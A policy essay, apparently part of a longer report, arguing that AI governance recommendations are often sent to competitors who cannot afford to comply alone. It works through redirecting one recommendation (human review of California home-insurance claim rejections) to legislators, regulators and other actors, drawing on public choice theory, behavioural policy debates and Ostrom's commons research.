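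Others doubt that any treaty would hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that even a small lead could be decisive, so each side would be tempted to break an agreement before the other did. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and still ran a huge secret programme to develop them. On this view, the United States should stay ahead and offer China a deal from a position of strength.

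As with a pact between companies, the strength of this objection depends on whether inspectors can find a secret project before it succeeds, and faster AI research gives them less time. Better algorithms also make cheating harder to detect, because a secret project needs fewer chips. A treaty on training is therefore probably easier to verify now than it will be later.

Governments can prepare for an agreed limit on AI without waiting for each other. The United States could require its AI developers to host evaluators, count the chips in its large data centres and test ways to prove what a chip has been used for. These steps would not slow American companies much, so the country would lose little if China refused to follow. If China later agreed to a limit, each government would already have a way to show that it was complying.

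## Why do recommendations go to actors who cannot follow them, and how can they be redirected?

Suppose a consultant studies the two translation agencies, finds that Agency A automated because Agency B was taking its clients, and advises A to go back to human translators. If the finding is right, following the advice would cost A $130,000 a year, so A probably won't do it. The consultant has made an addressing error, which means finding that competition causes a harm and then asking one of the competitors to stop causing it. The recommended action may be right, but the request went to an actor that can't afford it, when someone else could change what it costs.

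A well-known example in AI policy is the open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The signatories described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" and called on all of them to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab paused. The signatories also said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly, but they named no government, agency or law.

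### Recent recommendations

Documents from 2025 and 2026 tend to make milder versions of the mistake. Kulveit and colleagues, who expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, propose "regulatory frameworks mandating human oversight for critical decisions". These would bind all rivals, so the proposal doesn't ask one company to hold back alone. They also warn that AI companies have reason to resist regulation, but they don't say which legislature or agency should act, so readers who agree don't know whom to contact.

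Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic faces a real collective action problem, but write that it "could have made more unilateral commitments". This request is defensible because the commitments they suggest would require little sacrifice, and because Williams and Freund also want stronger regulation.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls on all enterprises to meet their obligations by "proactively disclosing the technical characteristics and potential impacts of AI systems". A company that did this thoroughly would tell customers about faults that its rivals kept quiet. If this disadvantage stops companies from disclosing, the request should go to national governments, which the same document makes primarily responsible for regulation.

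Even a request to the right actor can be too vague to use. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of AI committees in American states, quotes Alaska's advice to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". Only a legislature can do that, but legislators would have to decide what counts as misuse before they could draft a bill.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to avoiding the error. In its Delphi study, 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. They put the chance that competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) by 2030 at about 17%, or 7% if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. For most of the 24 risks in the study, the experts held developers of general-purpose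 AI and governance bodies most responsible.

Saeri and colleagues write that without outside constraints, the most responsible actors have "structural reasons not to act on that responsibility". They point to regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules rather than asking developers to be more careful, though they don't say which government should adopt which measure. Their survey also shows how recommendations can be misdirected. It defined responsibility by an actor's obligation to address a risk, its capability to do so and its part in causing the harm, so a developer can score highly on all three and still lose money by acting.

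No published review appears to count how often AI recommendations go to actors who cannot follow them. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) comes closest. It surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, of which 27 addressed several groups at once, 24 addressed the issuer's own members, employees or a similar circle, and 13 didn't specify an audience. An employer can enforce guidelines on its own staff but not on its rivals. When guidelines address several groups, each can wait for another to go first.

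### Why the mistake recurs

The economist James Buchanan made a similar complaint about his own profession in a 1977 paper, writing that most economists "talk as if they are advising a benevolent despot" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). He credited the point to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, to whom he also paid tribute in his Nobel *Banquet speech* (Buchanan, 1986). No such despot exists, because governments consist of ordinary voters, politicians and officials who act partly for themselves. Writers on AI often address a similar figure, the benevolent chief executive who can do whatever she is persuaded is right. Agency A's owner is benevolent, but clients who can leave for B limit what she can do.

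Buchanan helped found public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. According to another passage on Cafe Hayek, public choice theorists don't see their work as a basis for "preaching to the players". They expect people to keep following their incentives, so they look for better rules.

In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) describe how their field, behavioural science, came to neglect rules. In the i-frame, a problem comes from individuals' weaknesses, and the remedy is to help them choose better. In the s-frame, it comes from the system of laws and institutions in which they choose. Chater and Loewenstein worked for years mainly on i-frame measures such as nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, but the results disappointed them. They cite an analysis of 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people,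 in which the average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in academic journals.

Chater and Loewenstein also argue that i-frame measures can crowd out better ones. In one set of experiments, people who learned that a nudge towards green energy was possible became less willing to support a carbon tax. Chater and Loewenstein say companies that oppose regulation have long encouraged this thinking by presenting pollution or obesity as a matter of personal responsibility. The two have since extended the argument in a book, *It's On You*, which Loewenstein discusses in an interview with Bittel, *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*.

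Ordinary research methods also favor advice to individual actors. A government can send different letters to randomly chosen taxpayers and compare the results, but it can rarely give half of them a different tax system. Similarly, AI researchers can test a review procedure inside one company much more easily than a law on half an industry, so advice to the company comes with better evidence.

Chater and Loewenstein write about individuals, and their argument applies to firms only by analogy. Firms have lawyers and lobbyists and can help change the rules they work under. *Regulating AI* found that industry played the most central role in shaping most state committees' recommendations, followed by government and academia. That gives companies an opportunity to favour voluntary or vague measures, although the study doesn't show that they caused the vagueness.

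The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of nudging, rejects much of this in *The real world of policymaking*. He says behavioural scientists in government already spend most of their time on system change, such as fuel economy standards. After working on more than 2,000 regulations, he knows of no case in which an i-frame measure stopped an s-frame one. He dismisses the surveys on crowding out because answering a survey question is very different from voting on a law. He also calls the account of corporate influence a conspiracy theory, and says it overlooks trade-offs and reasonable disagreement about the right policy.

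In *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argue that no conspiracy is necessary, because each company lobbies for its own interests. They distinguish a good-faith view, in which problems persist because nobody knows the solution, from a conflictual view, in which problems persist because somebody profits from them. They give the example of tobacco, where governments knew early on that taxes and bans would reduce smoking, but cigarette companies fought these measures for decades.

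Sunstein is right that the surveys don't show what happens in a legislature. His experience is also incomplete evidence, since an official sees the proposals that reach the government but not the ones nobody drafted because a voluntary scheme seemed enough. So crowding out is plausible for AI policy but unproven. Addressing advice to an actor who can't follow it does damage either way, because the advice fails even if it displaces nothing better.

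### Redirecting one recommendation

Someone who wants to redirect a recommendation can ask five questions:

1. What does the addressee lose by complying alone?
2. Who can change that loss for all its competitors?
3. What would that actor gain by doing so?
4. Who would resist?
5. What can the original addressee still do alone?

The common advice that "companies should keep a human in charge of consequential decisions" covers too many decisions to have a single answer, so we will look at one of them, the rejection of home insurance claims in California.

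A hypothetical insurer has 100,000 customers who each pay $1,500 a year, and it makes a profit of $100 on each, or $10 million in total. Its software rejects 2,000 claims a year without human review. If an adjuster spent two hours on each rejection at $60 an hour, the reviews would cost $240,000. If adjusters overturned one rejection in ten, and those claims averaged $15,000, the insurer would pay out another $3 million. Almost all of the cost of human review would come from paying valid claims that the software had rejected.

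The insurer could absorb the $3.24 million and lose about a third of its profit, or it could raise its price by $32 and lose some customers to cheaper rivals. If one in ten left, its profit would fall by $1 million. The company would survive, so "cannot afford" is too strong, but its managers would have to explain the loss to shareholders every year.

The California legislature could reduce that loss for every competitor. It already requires human review when health insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary, and it could pass a similar rule for home insurance. All home insurers would then have to pay for review, so most could raise their prices without losing customers to one another. The state's insurance commissioner, who already licenses insurers and examines how they treat customers, could enforce the rule.

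*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) advises naming the "statute, rule, budget line, or contract clause" that will enforce each recommendation, and who can invoke it. It praises North Carolina's Roadmap for giving all 25 of its recommendations an owner and a date. It also proposes letting affected people enforce a duty through a complaint or lawsuit where the harm is serious enough. Assigning an owner and a date helps, but the owner also needs a reason to act.

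California's insurance commissioner has a reason to act, because voters elect the commissioner and homeowners whose claims are rejected complain loudly, especially after a wildfire. Legislators could claim credit with the same voters, and they could adapt the health insurance law.

Resistance would come mainly from insurers with bad software. Suppose one insurer's adjusters would overturn one rejection in five instead of one in ten. Its costs would rise by $62 per customer, but competition would limit its price increase to about $32. It would lose $3 million a year, so it would have good reason to spend heavily on lobbying. Software suppliers might also resist, as might some homeowners who would rather save $32.

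The reviews could become a formality, as in health insurance, which would save the insurer nearly all of the $3.24 million. The commissioner's staff should therefore re-examine a sample of rejected claims.

Meanwhile, the insurer that first received the recommendation could still afford to have adjusters check 100 randomly chosen rejections a year. In this example, that would cost $162,000, including the extra claims paid, or less than 2% of its profit. If the adjusters overturned ten, the insurer would know that its true error rate was probably between 5% and 18%, an estimate the legislature could also use.

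The redirected recommendation would read:

> The California legislature should bar home insurers from rejecting a claim unless a qualified adjuster with the authority to approve the claim has examined the file. The insurance commissioner should re-examine 100 rejected claims a year at each large insurer, publish the error rates and fine insurers whose reviews are a formality. Customers should have the right to see the adjuster's reasons, and to sue if no adjuster reviewed the claim. Until the legislature acts, each insurer should check 100 random rejections a year and report the results to the commissioner.

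This version is longer than the original and covers much less. Hiring, lending and medical decisions would each need their own version, often addressed to a different actor. For freight terminals that actor might be the dockworkers' union, and for hospital translations it might be the hospitals that buy them.

### When the legislature has rivals too

Passing and enforcing a common rule takes work, and those who would benefit can leave that work to others, which is known as the second-order collective action problem. The home insurance rule would be worth $15,000 to each customer whose valid claim the software would have refused, but nobody knows in advance who those customers will be. Each customer can therefore expect to gain only about $30 a year in claims, and to pay about as much in higher premiums. Hardly anyone will travel to the state capital to support the rule for that, while the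 insurer with the worst software has $3 million a year at stake. *Award ceremony speech*, delivered at Buchanan's Nobel ceremony, describes the general pattern in which well-organised producers gain at the expense of consumers, who are harder to organise. It adds that attempts to correct market failures can create equally serious "policy failures".

Recommending that the legislature regulate can repeat the mistake of addressing an actor that can't easily act alone, because the legislature competes with other states for insurers. State Farm, California's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new applications for home policies in the state in May 2023, citing construction costs, disaster risk and the price of reinsurance. Legislators who remember that may hesitate to add even a small cost. Standards bodies have a similar weakness, because companies with large staffs can send experts to every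 meeting while small firms and consumer groups can't.

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1997) argue in *Will Free Trade with Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?* that if self-interest already determines what governments do, telling one to lower tariffs makes no more sense than telling a monopolist to lower prices. They call this the determinacy paradox. Buchanan's answer was to advise the people who write the rules of politics, but O'Flaherty and Bhagwati reply that those people have interests too. They cite a provision on bingo games for senior citizens in New Jersey's constitution, which suggests that ordinary politics shapes constitutions as well.

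They think some advice can still be useful, because people who have to make a decision need information, however predictable an outside observer might find them. But advice can work only when certain people give it to certain others at certain times. One of their examples is tolls on the Hudson River crossings. Economists had known since at least 1959 that higher tolls at peak hours could make New Yorkers better off, but in 1997 nobody had yet found out how to get them adopted. The Port Authority introduced cheaper off-peak tolls in 2001, once many drivers were paying electronically.

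This means asking the five questions again about each new addressee, and stopping at one that would gain by acting now. If insurers block the bill in California, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might be better addressees. They buy a large share of American mortgages and already set conditions for the insurance on those homes. A wrongly rejected claim can leave them with a loan on a damaged house, so they have their own reason to insist on proper reviews. If no actor at any level would gain, an honest adviser should say so. Dasdan does this and describes his analysis as "diagnostic rather than prescriptive".

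A redirected recommendation can also do more harm than the original. Johnson and Dana, commenting on Chater and Loewenstein, warn that poor nudging wastes resources but "poor regulation can lay waste to us all". Chater and Loewenstein agree that caution is needed, and add that the worst rules are often those that powerful interests write for themselves.

### Rules that rivals enforce themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that solved the second-order problem without waiting for a government. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes about a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey who used to fight over the best spots. They listed the fishing sites, drew lots for them each September, and moved one site along every day so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. Anyone who took a good site out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was. Monitoring took almost no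 extra effort, because each fisher was protecting his own catch.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half the money, so he had a reason to do a job that benefited everyone else.

Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements of this kind tended to share. AI rivals have few of them:

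| Feature | Frontier developers | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Partly, but new developers keep arriving | No |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Disputed, since an equal speed limit favours the leader | In a few industries |
| Members help to make the rules | Partly, through talks that a lawsuit now challenges | Mainly through union contracts |
| Monitors who answer to the members | Evaluators at some companies, but no common limit to check | Rarely |
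| Penalties that start small and grow | None agreed | Rarely |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | None agreed | Arbitration under some union contracts |
| A government that lets them organise | Doubtful under American antitrust law | Yes for unions, doubtful for firms |
| Local groups within larger ones | No international layer with binding rules | Rarely |

The lack of easy monitoring may be the hardest problem to fix. A fisher at Alanya could see another boat, but OpenAI can't see what Google is training. Törbel's method of paying people who catch violations would be easier to copy. California already protects AI company employees who report dangers, and a legislature could also pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does this for people who report serious financial violations, giving them 10 to 30% of the money it collects.

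Ostrom's groups also had a stronger motive than most rivals using AI, because the fishers lived off the fishery they were protecting. Insurers, by contrast, could agree on a rule that suits all of them but leaves customers' valid claims unpaid.

### When to ask anyway

Some requests are worth making even when the actor will probably refuse. A company that can't make money without doing something seriously wrong ought to stop, and competition doesn't change that. But it is a mistake to rely on the company's compliance to protect people.

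Asking can also establish a norm before a law exists. Jedlička argues that how people interpret AI can create coalitions and political demands, which then change how the technology spreads. No leading lab paused after the 2023 letter, but by 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies were asking for tools to pace development. Nobody can show that the letter led to this request, because AI had changed so much in between. There is better evidence that the developers' voluntary safety policies had an influence, since they gave legislators something to copy.

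A refusal can be useful too. When a company declines a specific public request and explains why, legislators learn what it thinks compliance would cost. If the harm later occurs, the company will find it harder to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it. This works only if the request is precise enough to refuse. Any company can say it supports "responsible AI", but asking whether an adjuster reads every rejected claim requires a yes or no answer.

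In the experiments on green energy, support for a carbon tax increased when people also learned how little the nudge would achieve. This suggests that anyone who asks a single company to hold back should say in the same document how little that will achieve alone, and which law or contract would bind its rivals.
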